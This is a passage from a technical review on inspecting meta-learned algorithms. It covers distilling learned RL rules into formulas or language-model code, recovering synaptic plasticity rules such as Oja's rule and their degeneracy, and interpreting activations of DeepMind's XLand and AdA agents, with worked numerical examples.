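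An inspector can learn from this what the predictions track, but she also needs to know how the meta-network uses them. The same forecast of a large reward could raise an action's probability, change how fast the agent learns or help train other predictions. Oh and colleagues present the rule as a neural network that can be more flexible than simple equations, and don't offer a formula in its place. They have released the code and the weights of the version trained on 103 environments, so others can run experiments on it. But its loss depends on many predictions whose meaning is learned, and no single heat map could show how it depends on all of them.

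### Comparing ways to obtain an algorithm

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five methods. The first meta-trained a network in the usual way. The next three distilled that network into, respectively, a network of the same size, a smaller network and a formula. In the fifth, a language model, o3-mini, proposed algorithms as code. It started from a hand-written algorithm and was given each attempt's score. The researchers rated the methods roughly as follows:

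| Method | Extra runs in the environment | Readability | Handles complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained network | Many | Bad | Best |
| Same-size distilled network | None | Bad | Good |
| Smaller distilled network | None | Bad | Good |
| Formula | None | Medium | Bad |
| Language model's code | Few | Good | Medium |

Goldie and colleagues rated readability by their own judgement. Formulas scored below code because the search fills them with unexplained constants, while the language model's code comes with comments and a rationale. The researchers also chose the best-fitting formulas over simpler ones because the best-fitting ones trained better agents.

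For Lu and colleagues' drift function, all three kinds of distillation performed about as well as the original network. The language model's versions did worse in the environments used for meta-training but best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For a simple learned optimizer with eight inputs, the language model's code did best by far, although it also used a learning rate tuned for each environment. One of the formulas for this optimizer produced invalid numbers in new environments.

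Both readable methods failed on OPEN, a learned optimizer with about 20 inputs. The formula distilled from the version trained on Ant uses only the size of one running average and a random number, and the average barely affects the result. The formula failed because it doesn't include the direction of the gradient, so its updates can't be aimed at reducing the loss. Readability helps here because anyone can diagnose the failure without running the formula.

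The researchers did not attempt symbolic distillation on recurrent optimizers. Zheng and colleagues had handled memory by giving the search the last 20 gradients, but with 20 inputs per step, the same approach would require about 400 variables. Even copying a recurrent version of OPEN into another network went badly. The researchers trained the copies on sequences of 20 or 100 steps, while OPEN runs for up to tens of thousands of steps.

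Testing a formula only on short sequences can miss large errors in a slowly decaying memory. Suppose the learned rule keeps a velocity $v'=0.999v+g$ and the formula that replaces it uses a coefficient of 0.998. If both velocities start at zero and the gradient is always 1, they reach 19.8 and 19.6 after 20 steps, a difference of 1%. After 1,000 steps they are 632 and 432, and they eventually settle at 1,000 and 500.

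Goldie and colleagues conclude that formulas are unlikely to improve performance, contrary to an earlier suggestion that formulas should generalize better. They recommend asking a language model instead whenever there is a good algorithm to start from. This is reasonable advice for performance, but their evidence is thin because they did only one meta-training run per algorithm. Their language model was also from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so a newer model may not fail on OPEN as theirs did.

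### Searching over programs

Researchers who need a readable result can also skip the network and search over programs from the start. An evolutionary search of this kind produced Lion, an optimizer from 2023. Goldie and colleagues report that the search evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run, even though it began from hand-written optimizers. They did not test this method because every evaluation in reinforcement learning requires training an agent in a simulator. Language models propose better candidates than random mutation does, so searches that use them typically test tens of programs.

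Google DeepMind has combined the two approaches in AlphaEvolve, which evolves code using language models. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it found new algorithms for games with hidden information that outperformed the best existing ones through "non-intuitive mechanisms". People who read all the code in these programs may therefore still be surprised that they work.

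### Readable code and understood code

Short code can have consequences that its author never mentions. For MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Goldie and colleagues' language model proposed the drift function

$$f=\max\Big(0,\;A\Big[\tfrac{x^2}{2}-\ln\Big(1+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\Big)\Big]\Big),\qquad x=\frac{\ln r}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is PPO's limit. The bracket is never negative, so whenever the advantage is negative, the penalty is zero. The function therefore puts no brake at all on making bad actions less likely, whereas PPO stops pushing at its limit. The language model's comment on that line mentions only multiplying by the advantage and keeping the result non-negative. The function also satisfies all the conditions in *Mirror Learning*, so checking those wouldn't have exposed the missing brake.

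A formula can also lose a property that the network had by design. The one that Goldie and colleagues distilled from the drift network trained on MinAtar contains the term

$$\tanh\Big(\frac{(r-1)A}{\max(1.32^2,\;A-\ln r)}\Big).$$

For $A=1$, this makes the formula rise from $r=1$ with a slope of about $1/1.32^2\approx0.57$, but the theory requires a slope of zero. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, although the formula trained agents about as well as the network did. An inspector can find this violation with a few lines of algebra, but only if she knows which property to check. The formula distilled from the Ant version passes the same check.

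This algebra describes a single update, but some effects of a rule appear only over a whole training run. Neither Lu and colleagues' network nor their formula contains a term that rewards randomness, which designers often add to keep an agent exploring. On Ant, both still produced policies that stayed considerably more random than PPO's throughout training. The researchers could explain this from the two features they had found, but they had to train agents and measure how random their policies were to confirm it.

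## Recovering synaptic plasticity rules and testing whether they are the right ones

Zheng and colleagues tested their search on momentum and Adam, whose formulas they knew, before using it to look for formulas behind learned optimizers. Researchers who study synaptic plasticity rely much more heavily on this kind of check. They simulate a network whose connections change by a rule they wrote, give a search only the results, and see whether it recovers the rule. They eventually want to study the brain, where nobody can yet track large numbers of synapses during learning, so they have to infer the rule from neural activity or animal behavior.

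Plasticity rules suit this test because they are short and use few quantities. In the simplest case, these are the activity $x$ of the sending neuron, the activity $y$ of the receiving neuron and the strength $w$ of the connection between them.

### From candidate terms to a rule

Most of the searches below follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Choose candidate terms $F_k$, such as $xy$ or $w$, and write the weight change as a weighted sum, $\Delta w = \eta\sum_k \theta_k F_k(x,y,w)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.
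2. Start a network with random connections, let it change under the current coefficients $\theta_k$, and score the result. The score can measure how well the network does a job or how closely its activity matches a recording.
3. In an outer loop, adjust the coefficients to improve the score over many such networks.
4. Add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes unneeded ones to zero, and delete those terms.
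5. Test the remaining rule on new networks and new inputs.

The usual test case is Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja published in 1982. For a neuron with output $y = w\cdot x$, it is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w).$$

The term $yx$ is Hebb's rule, which on its own makes the weights grow without limit. The term $-y^2w$ shrinks them. If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, the output is 0.6. The Hebbian term is $(0.6, 0)$ and the shrinking term subtracts $0.36\times(0.6, 0.8) = (0.216, 0.288)$, so the change is $\eta(0.384, -0.288)$, which strengthens the connection from the active input and weakens the other.

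A small step changes the squared length of $w$ by about $2\eta y^2(1-\|w\|^2)$, so the length moves towards 1 and stays there. If the inputs average zero, $w$ settles on their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose every recorded output is 1 or −1. Then $y^2 = 1$, and the term $y^2w$ equals the weight decay term, $w$, at every step. The rule $\Delta w = \eta(yx - w)$ fits the records exactly as well as Oja's rule, and so does any mixture $yx - c\,y^2w - (1-c)\,w$. The penalty is also the same for every $c$ from 0 to 1, because the absolute coefficients of the two shrinking terms sum to 1. Longer recordings don't help if the outputs keep the same magnitude.

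Elsewhere the rules differ. In the example above, where the output was 0.6, the rule with weight decay gives $\eta(0, -0.8)$, while Oja's rule gives $\eta(0.384, -0.288)$. The difference can be much larger over a whole lifetime. For a neuron with one connection and a constant input of 2, Oja's rule gives $\Delta w = 4\eta w(1-w^2)$, so a small positive weight grows to 1 and stops. The rule with weight decay gives $\Delta w = 3\eta w$, so the weight grows forever. An inspector could therefore fit her data perfectly and still be wrong about whether the weights stay bounded.

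She can check for this problem before the search by calculating every candidate term on her records and testing whether any of them is nearly a weighted sum of the others. If one is, she needs inputs that drive the neuron to other levels of activity.

### Recovering known rules from the job they do

Confavreux, Zenke and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-learning approach to (re)discover plasticity rules that carve a desired function*, searched for a plasticity rule given only the function it should produce. Each candidate rule was a weighted sum of 27 terms, formed by multiplying powers of 0, 1 or 2 of the input $x$, the output $y$ and the weight $w$. Oja's rule has a coefficient of 1 on $xy$, −1 on $y^2w$ and 0 on the other 25 terms. Starting from small random coefficients, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted them to reduce the distance between a neuron's final weights and the first principal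 component of its inputs, typically averaged over 20 datasets. It recovered Oja's rule for neurons with up to 100 inputs.

They then searched for two rules at once, in a network with up to 50 inputs and 5 output neurons. The outputs should pick out the first five principal components. They do this if the input connections follow Oja's rule and the connections among the outputs follow an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between neurons that are active together. The search found both rules up to a constant factor, which the researchers attribute to the penalty on the coefficients. Computing time grew exponentially with network size.

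These are good demonstrations that the search works, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose tasks that the rules were already known to perform, and the 27 terms included those in the correct rules. They plot the coefficients converging but give no table of errors, and they report no test with noisy data.

### Inferring rules from activity and behaviour

Recovering a plasticity rule from recordings is harder than finding one for a stated task. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, simulated a one-layer network that learned by Oja's rule and recorded only the activity of its neurons. They then gave the same inputs to a model network with the same architecture, and adjusted the 27 coefficients of its plasticity rule by gradient descent until its activity matched the recording at every step. The coefficients on $xy$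 and $y^2w$ approached 1 and −1, as in Oja's rule, and the rest approached zero. The model's weights also came to follow the true weights, although the fitting did not use them.

To test robustness, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the recorded activity and hid some of the neurons. They repeated the fits with 50 random seeds and scored each by the $R^2$ between true and inferred weights in new simulations. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but it stayed high when only half the neurons were visible. When the noise was heavy and few neurons were visible, the search no longer found a short rule. Real recordings often have both problems, and the wiring of the real circuit may also differ from the model's.

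Mehta and colleagues then tried to infer rules from behaviour alone. A simulated animal accepted or rejected a stimulus 240 times and sometimes received a reward. In the rules they tested, $r$ is the reward minus its recent average. The table shows how well the candidate-term method recovered the weights and the neural activity, and how much of the behaviour it explained.

| True rule | Weights, $R^2$ | Activity, $R^2$ | Behaviour explained |
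|---|---|---|---|
| $xr$ | 0.78 | 0.94 | 62% |
| $xr^2 - 0.05y$ | 0.96 | 0.97 | 34% |
| $xr - 0.05w$ | 0.70 | 0.86 | 52% |
| $xr^2 - 0.05xwr$ | 0.78 | 0.92 | 51% |
| $xywr - 0.05r$ | 0.41 | 0.51 | 84% |

The model explained behaviour best in the case where it recovered the weights worst. This may be partly because choices are easier to predict under some rules than others, and each figure averages only three runs. But even within a single rule, $xr$, lengthening the record from 240 to 960 choices raised the share of behaviour explained from 62% to 74% while the $R^2$ for the weights fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The researchers suspect overfitting. Accurate predictions of an animal's choices are therefore poor evidence that the inferred rule is right.

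They also point out that a neuron's output can saturate. Once the output is close to its maximum, the weights can keep growing with almost no effect on activity, so a model can match the activity well but get the weights wrong. This is very similar to the example above, in which every output had the same magnitude.

Their real data came from 18 fruit flies that chose between two odours, each with its own chance of a reward. Adding a term in the synaptic weight $w$ to a rule based on reward and input activity improved the fit ($p = 5\times10^{-5}$), and its coefficient was negative, which suggests that the flies' synapses decay and the flies forget. The result held on data left out of the fit and is good evidence for some kind of decay. But neither rule included the receiving neuron's activity $y$, so the result can't distinguish plain decay from a term like Oja's $y^2w$. Mehta and colleagues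 cite earlier evidence that this activity doesn't affect reward learning in that part of the fly's brain.

An inspector may only need to know the class of a learning rule, not its whole formula. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) describes training many simulated networks with different classes of learning rule, then using a classifier to tell the classes apart from summary statistics of the weights or activity. The classifier also worked on architectures left out of its training data. Activity statistics were more robust than weight statistics when measurements were noisy or covered few neurons, and recordings of several hundred neurons may be enough. But such a classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on.

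### Rules found under random feedback

Researchers can also search for rules that nobody has written down. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a deep network, sends errors backwards through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. Nobody has found such connections in the brain. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections instead, but it learns slowly in deep networks.

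In *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023) searched for a rule that learns faster with random feedback. In each lifetime, a five-layer network with new random weights saw 250 images of characters from five classes, one at a time. Feedback alignment reached about 25% accuracy, little better than the 20% expected from guessing, while backpropagation reached about 70%. The researchers then used the outer loop to combine ten candidate terms, with a penalty on the coefficients. After about 600 lifetimes, three terms remained, and the resulting rule was nearly as accurate as backpropagation.

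Let $e$ be the error signal at a neuron. The surviving terms were:

- **A gradient-like term:** the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's activity, as in backpropagation.
- **A Hebbian-style error term:** the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's error.
- **Oja's rule**, applied to the activities.

The researchers tested what the added terms do by combining each separately with the gradient-like term. The error term mainly improved the error signals. In a three-layer network, the angles between the random-feedback errors and the true backpropagated ones in the two upper layers fell from 77° and 82° to 50° and 28°. The reason is visible in a simplified linear network, where the sending layer's errors are $e_{\text{send}} = Be_{\text{rec}}$ for a random feedback matrix $B$. Then

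$$e_{\text{rec}}\,e_{\text{send}}^\top = e_{\text{rec}}\,e_{\text{rec}}^\top B^\top,$$

and if the receiving layer's errors are uncorrelated and equally large, this averages to a multiple of $B^\top$. The term therefore moves the forward weights towards the mirror image of the feedback connections, which backpropagation has from the start.

Oja's rule barely changed the angles but still raised accuracy. It made the rows of each weight matrix closer to perpendicular to each other, so different neurons in the early layers picked out different features of the image.

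This is unusually clear evidence about what the parts of a discovered rule do, but weaker evidence that the three terms are the best ones. The researchers had excluded the plain Hebbian term $xy$ from the candidates because it made activity grow out of control, and used Oja's rule instead. The penalty also depends on the size of a term's coefficient rather than the size of its effect, so a term with naturally large values is penalized less because it needs only a small coefficient.

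In a follow-up, *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints*, Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum (2025) added Oja's rule to ordinary backpropagation. The networks learned handwritten digits from 5,000 images, one at a time. The combination did slightly worse than backpropagation alone with five layers, but much better with ten. Adding the rule also made it possible to train a five-layer network with badly scaled starting weights, which backpropagation alone hardly trained. For linear networks, the researchers prove that minimizing the reconstruction error associated with Oja's rule keeps the overall strength of the signal the same from layer to layer, and activity in their ten-layer network behaved similarly. In recurrent networks, adding the rule improved memory for an image over a delay of about 45 steps.

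Whether Oja's rule belongs in the formula thus depends on the network's depth and starting weights. A search that used only well-initialized five-layer networks with backpropagation might well have discarded it.

### Evolved rules for spiking neurons

The searches described so far could only weight terms that people had listed. *Evolving to learn* (Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole formulas. Symbolic distillation also searches for whole formulas, but it scores them on how well they fit an existing rule, while this search scored them on how well a network learned. The network's neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, as biological neurons do. Repeated runs of the search often ended in different formulas.

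In one task, a student neuron had to match the voltage of a teacher neuron. If $v$ is the teacher's voltage, $u$ the student's and $s$ the recent input at a connection, a known rule based on gradient descent is $\Delta w = \eta(v-u)s$. Two runs found exactly this rule. Another found

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(v-u)\,s\,\frac{2u-1}{v},$$

which performed about as well. When $u$ and $v$ are nearly equal and much larger than 1, the fraction is close to 2, so this is the known rule with twice the learning rate. The equivalence holds only in that range. With $v = 1$ and $u = 0.4$ the fraction is −0.2, and the rule pushes the student away from the teacher.

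Another task was to detect a recurring spike pattern among random ones. Two successful rules worked differently. One strengthened a connection whenever input and output spikes came close together, in either order. The other strengthened it if the input spike came first and weakened it if the output spike came first. Both also adjusted the weights after every spike, regardless of timing. Measuring the weight change when an input spike closely follows an output spike would distinguish the rules. If the weight is 0.5 and the timing factor is 0.8, the timing part of the change is $+0.4\eta$ under the first rule and $-1.6\eta$ under the second. Neuroscientists have measured a variety of such timing curves, and Jordan and colleagues suggest that some of the differences may not affect what the network can do.

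In a third task, the neuron learned from rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Some runs found a known rule, which scored 216. It multiplies recent activity at the synapse by $R-1$, where $R$ is the reward, so it changes nothing after a correct answer. Several new rules scored up to 256. Some of these change synapses after both correct and wrong answers early on, and mainly after wrong answers later. An experimenter could tell them apart from the known rule by checking whether early correct answers change synapses.

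### Degeneracy

Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same result. Confavreux and colleagues could write it down as an equation for one spiking neuron, whose inhibitory connections had to adapt until it fired 5 times per second. Their rule had six parameters, but the neuron's eventual firing rate depends on them only through

$$\nu_{\text{post}} = \frac{-\alpha\,\nu_{\text{pre}}}{\beta + H\,\nu_{\text{pre}}}.$$

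Here $\nu_{\text{pre}}$ is the firing rate of the inputs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weight changes after each input and output spike, and $H$ combines the other four parameters, which govern the Hebbian part of the rule. With $\alpha = -1$ and inputs at 10 spikes per second, the three rules below all reach the target, but their results differ when the input rate doubles.

| $\beta$ | $H$ | Output with inputs at 10 per second | Output with inputs at 20 per second |
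|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The search favoured rules that rely mainly on $\beta$, whereas an earlier hand-designed rule relies on a Hebbian term. Confavreux and colleagues attribute this to their set-up, which gave each neuron only one simulated minute to reach its target, because a large $\beta$ gets it there quickly. A search can therefore return a rule that reflects the time limit as much as the task.

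Degeneracy occurs in networks as well as in single neurons. In *Memories by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) searched for sets of plasticity rules that work together in large spiking networks, and found thousands that support forming and recalling memories.

*Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* shows that even Oja's rule can be hard to identify. In its experiments, a small neural network represented the plasticity rule and was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the resulting activity from activity produced by Oja's rule. The learned rules matched the statistics of the activity, including on data left out of training, but the weights never settled on the first principal component. Giving the rule access to different information, such as the average weight of all connections, led to yet another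 rule with the same activity. eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete beyond these experiments with Oja's rule.

This seems to contradict Mehta and colleagues, who recovered Oja's rule from activity, but they matched every output to a known input and allowed only 27 terms in the rule. The adversarial search matched only the overall distribution of activity and allowed almost any rule. For a linear neuron with three inputs, the outputs for three independent inputs are enough to calculate the weights, as long as the weights don't change between measurements. A distribution of outputs contains much less information because it doesn't record which input caused which output. Part of the degeneracy therefore comes from how the researchers scored the match, and better records could remove that part.

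A good fit is not enough to support a claim to have found "the" rule. The inspector should also show that her method recovers known rules from data with the same noise and coverage as her own, repeat the search from many starting points and with other candidate terms, and then look for an experiment for which the surviving rules make different predictions. If she can't run such an experiment, she can still report what the surviving rules have in common. In the inhibitory example, all three rules in the table have a negative $\alpha$ and a positive $\beta + H\nu_{\text{pre}}$. Inhibition therefore grows when the neuron fires too fast and shrinks when it fires too slowly, however much $\beta$ and $H$ each contribute to that sum.

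A researcher studying an artificial network can read every weight change and choose the inputs, so she can usually determine which learning rule it uses. But another run of the same outer loop may produce a different rule that works equally well, and she would have to redo her proofs for the new rule.

The ambiguity can extend to what a rule optimizes. Shervani-Tabar and colleagues describe Oja's rule as gradient descent on the error in reconstructing a neuron's input from its output. The rule $yx - w$ performs gradient ascent on $\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which favours strong outputs and small weights. If every recorded output has magnitude 1, the two rules produce the same updates, so the records fit both objectives equally well.

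## Inspecting agents trained in open-ended task spaces

Researchers who simulate a known plasticity rule can compare whatever their search finds with the rule they wrote. An agent trained on a vast supply of computer-generated tasks has no known solution to compare it with, because nobody can calculate the best way to play most of them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent and then examined what its activations represent (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021).

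### Worlds, games and goals in XLand

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional environment in which a program generates the worlds and the games. A world has floors at different heights, ramps, and movable objects such as purple spheres and yellow pyramids. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles alone have more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. Two or three players usually share a world, and each knows only its own goal.

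Goals consist of simple relations between players, objects and floors: holding, seeing, being near, being on, and their negations. An option is a set of relations that must all hold at once, and a goal is a list of up to three options, any one of which is enough. For example, a goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent while near a yellow sphere". If $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 when relation $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

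$$r = \max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}.$$

Suppose the player is near a yellow sphere and sees the opponent but holds nothing. The relations in the first option then have values (0, 1), with a minimum of 0, and those in the second have values (1, 1), with a minimum of 1, so the reward is 1. The player earns this reward at every step while this situation lasts. An episode has 900 steps, or about two minutes.

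The XLand agent receives its goal in coded form, along with a small colour image, its last action and a few readings about its movement and grip. It never receives its reward as an input, but it can work out from the image whether it has reached its goal, whereas the bandit player has to rely on rewards alone.

The agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, which makes it a memory-based meta-learner. It is unusual in that it can't learn from reward within a lifetime, though it can learn about its surroundings, such as where the ramp is.

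### Training tasks that shift as the agent improves

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task for training, the program ran the agent and a player that moved at random on it ten times each. It kept the task only if the agent usually beat the random player but rarely scored high, and the random player did poorly.

The thresholds for these tests also changed. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once and regularly replaced weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, making small random changes to the thresholds. They repeated this for five generations, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Over time, the training tasks shifted toward stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although nobody had programmed these trends. In a separate comparison, removing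 the task selection reduced performance by about 65%. The final agent earned some reward in every test task except those the researchers judged impossible even for a human.

When the training tasks shift, an inspector lacks a useful reference for the agent's behavior. Raventós and colleagues could compare their transformers with ridge regression because they knew the distribution of training tasks. In XLand, the distribution depended on the agent's past performance, so it's unclear what prior the agent should have learned. Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test also requires a Bayes-optimal player, which nobody has for XLand.

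### Mapping the agent's activations

The researchers examined three modules of the agent's network. An LSTM processes the images and other readings without access to the goal. A goal module encodes the goal. A third module, GOAT ("goal attention"), uses the encoded goal to select relevant information from the LSTM's output, and the agent's actions depend on the result.

The inspection had five steps:

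1. Run the trained agent on test tasks and record the output of each module. The main text gives the number of episodes as 30,000, but the appendix gives 3,000, with 60 randomly chosen moments from each. The appendix's total of 180,000 recorded states fits the smaller number.
2. Fit a Kohonen network to each module's activations. This is a flat sheet of 900 points, each of which also has a position in the space of activations. For each recorded activation, the program finds the nearest point and moves it slightly closer, along with its neighbours on the sheet. After many repetitions, neighbouring points correspond to similar activations, which gives a two-dimensional map of the module's internal states.
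3. Label every recorded state with known properties, such as whether the agent is holding an object.
4. Colour each point on the map by the share of its states that have the property.
5. Use the colours to guess whether a state has the property, and accept the property as represented if the balanced accuracy of these guesses is at least 0.8.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for states that have the property and one for states that don't:

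$$\text{BAC} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{all negatives}}\right).$$

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 states are rewarding and that the map has only three points.

| Point | Rewarding states | Other states | Share rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| B | 500 | 2,150 | 0.19 |
| C | 100 | 6,750 | 0.01 |

If we guess "rewarding" wherever the share is at least 0.5, only point A qualifies. We correctly identify 400 of the 1,000 rewarding states and 8,900 of the 9,000 others, so the balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(0.40+0.989)\approx0.69$ and the property fails. If we lower the threshold to 0.15, points A and B both qualify. We correctly identify 900 of the 1,000 rewarding states and 6,750 of the 9,000 others, so the balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(0.90+0.75)=0.825$ and the property passes.

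Always guessing "not rewarding" would be right for 90% of the states, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. Even so, 0.8 is a modest standard, because in the example that passes, only 900 of the 3,150 states classified as rewarding (29%) really are. Stooke and colleagues describe their classifier as a majority vote, which would mean a threshold of 0.5, but their formula uses whichever threshold gives the best score. As the example shows, the choice of threshold can decide whether a property counts as represented.

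They do not mention a test on held-out episodes or a comparison with an untrained network. The missing comparison matters more, because probes did well on untrained networks in Hennig and colleagues' experiments.

### What the maps showed

The LSTM's output showed whether the episode was in roughly its first or second half and whether the agent was holding an object. Both properties were missing from the goal module but reappeared in GOAT's output. Holding an object is one of the agent's inputs, so finding it in the activations only shows that the network passes it along. The information about time is more interesting because the agent's inputs don't include a clock. But a recurrent network's memory can also drift after a reset without being trained to keep time, so this result particularly needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

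The maps also showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state. Stooke and colleagues consider this significant because the agent has to infer it from images and its goal. The agent does infer it, but training encouraged this quite directly. As a side task, the network learned from correct answers to predict which relations in its goal currently held. These relations and the goal together determine the reward. The network also had to predict future reward, and was trained partly with the help of a separate predictor that, unlike the network, received the last reward. The finding therefore shows that this training worked, but is weaker evidence that the agent would learn to recognize success without it.

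The researchers found no sign in any module that the agent tracks all the relations in its goal, including those in options it isn't pursuing. They conclude that it has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings. Their test doesn't quite support this, because they looked in the activations for whether all of the network's predictions about these relations were correct. A network could predict most relations well without its activations showing when it has made a mistake. A more direct test would colour the map by one unpursued relation at a time, such as whether the black cube is really near the yellow sphere.

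A two-dimensional map can also miss information that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so an inspector should test for the same relation with an ordinary probe before concluding that it is absent.

The number of options in the goal was visible in the goal module but not in GOAT's output. The researchers suggest that the network needs this number to process the goal but not to choose an action.

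### Value consistency

GOAT predicts the future reward for the whole goal and for each option. If the predicted reward is higher for an option than for the whole goal, GOAT gives more weight to the internal state associated with that option. This mechanism is part of the design, so an inspector can read it from the code instead of inferring it from behaviour.

The optimal value of a goal with several options can't be lower than the optimal value of any single option. Any plan that satisfies option 1 also satisfies "option 1 or option 2", so it earns at least as much under the whole goal. If the agent predicts a reward of 120 for option 1 and 70 for option 2, its prediction for the whole goal should be at least 120. Stooke and colleagues found that the agent's predictions were consistent with this rule about 90% of the time for goals with two or three options.

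Like the martingale test, this check doesn't require the correct answers. A network can pass it while being wrong, for instance by always predicting 500 for the whole goal and 10 for each option. Training also penalized the network for breaking the rule, so a high figure is unsurprising.

### Changing the goal partway through an episode

During training, the agent's goal never changed within an episode. The researchers tested what happens when it does, using 500 tasks in which each goal was a single relation and the other players stood still. They gave the agent a new goal after 450 steps and scored it on the next 900. Erasing the agent's memory when the goal changed made almost no difference to its scores.

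The old goal therefore had no lasting influence strong enough to affect the score. This is useful evidence about what the agent pursues, but the agent's architecture makes the result likely. The LSTM doesn't receive the goal, and GOAT has no memory of its own, so the agent could carry the old goal forward only indirectly, through what it had done and seen. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this arrangement makes the agent flexible.

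The comparison also suggests that the agent gained little from remembering the 450 steps it had spent in the world before the change, since it had no clear advantage over an agent that remembered nothing. Perhaps the new goals were too simple for knowledge of the layout to help, or the benefits of remembering offset some harm from the old goal.

### "Content" agents and deliberate experiments

The researchers describe some of the agent's states and behaviour in human terms. For example, they saw similar patterns on the Kohonen maps at the end of two episodes in which the agent had reached its goal, and called this a "content" state. The evidence supports only the claim that certain activations tend to occur when the agent is earning reward and predicts more of it, and calling them contentment adds nothing that an inspector could check.

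In another episode, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It brought the cubes together, turned to look at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement, looked at it, and left the cubes alone. Stooke and colleagues call this experimentation, but suggest it could also be a general fallback for when the agent doesn't know what to do. An agent that shuffles objects at random until it recognizes success would behave in much the same way.

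They are similarly careful about an episode in which the agent threw objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp. The agent then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed it. It may have been looking for a ramp or just disturbing its surroundings. It failed on tasks that required several ramps.

Apart from erasing the whole memory in the goal-change test, the researchers altered no activations to test these interpretations. A suitable test would shift the agent's activations towards those typical of a rewarding state while it is still shuffling the cubes. If the agent uses this signal to decide when to stop, it should stop with the cubes in the wrong arrangement, while a control shift should have no such effect. Researchers have used similar causal tests to look for planning in other agents.

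### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's next agent of this type, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), receives its previous reward as an input and can learn from it. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. It plays the same task several times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial, so a lifetime covers all the trials of one task.

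The new version of XLand adds rules that the agent may have to discover. When certain objects meet, they vanish and others may appear. In one test task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world contained none. One hidden rule created the cube and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes reached a dead end. Given more trials, it collected the right objects and combined them more efficiently. After eight trials, its score was close to that of a version trained further on the test tasks.

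AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA couldn't solve some tasks, such as those that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in its training tasks.

Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", but they base this on its scores and movements, not on an inspection of its memory. Suppose one of six pairs of objects works and an agent can try one pair per trial. If it never repeats a failed pair, it needs 3.5 trials on average to find the right one, compared with 6 if it picks at random each time. An average near 3.5 would show that the agent remembers its failures, but not that it represents competing hypotheses and chooses actions to distinguish between them.

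Two experiments give indirect evidence about AdA's memory. In the first, agents trained on up to 24 trials instead of 6 kept improving for longer, especially with a longer memory. The researchers conclude that AdA draws on many past trials, not just the last one. In the second, a different agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then scored higher than it did without this demonstration, although it had never trained on demonstrations. This shows that experience in its memory can improve later behaviour even when AdA didn't choose the actions. But a demonstration reveals the hidden rules, a good route and the final arrangement all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them AdA used.

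### Later inspections

Nobody appears to have examined AdA's memory in as much depth as Stooke and colleagues examined the first XLand agent. A limited literature search covering 2024 to 2026 found no such study. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tracks where a simpler meta-learning agent goes in a small grid world. The agent visited many squares in its first few episodes and later concentrated on paths to the nearest goal. Sometimes it found a goal early by chance and stopped exploring, and sometimes it kept walking into walls. Maps of visited squares can reveal such failures, but they don't show what the agent remembers.

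*From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies how transformers learn from reward in context. In new environments, its transformer did much better than Q-learning agents given the same experience. But from starting locations that the transformer had encountered before seeing any reward, a simple Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table did about as well. Breaking results down by starting location shows where a learned algorithm has an advantage, which an average score would hide.

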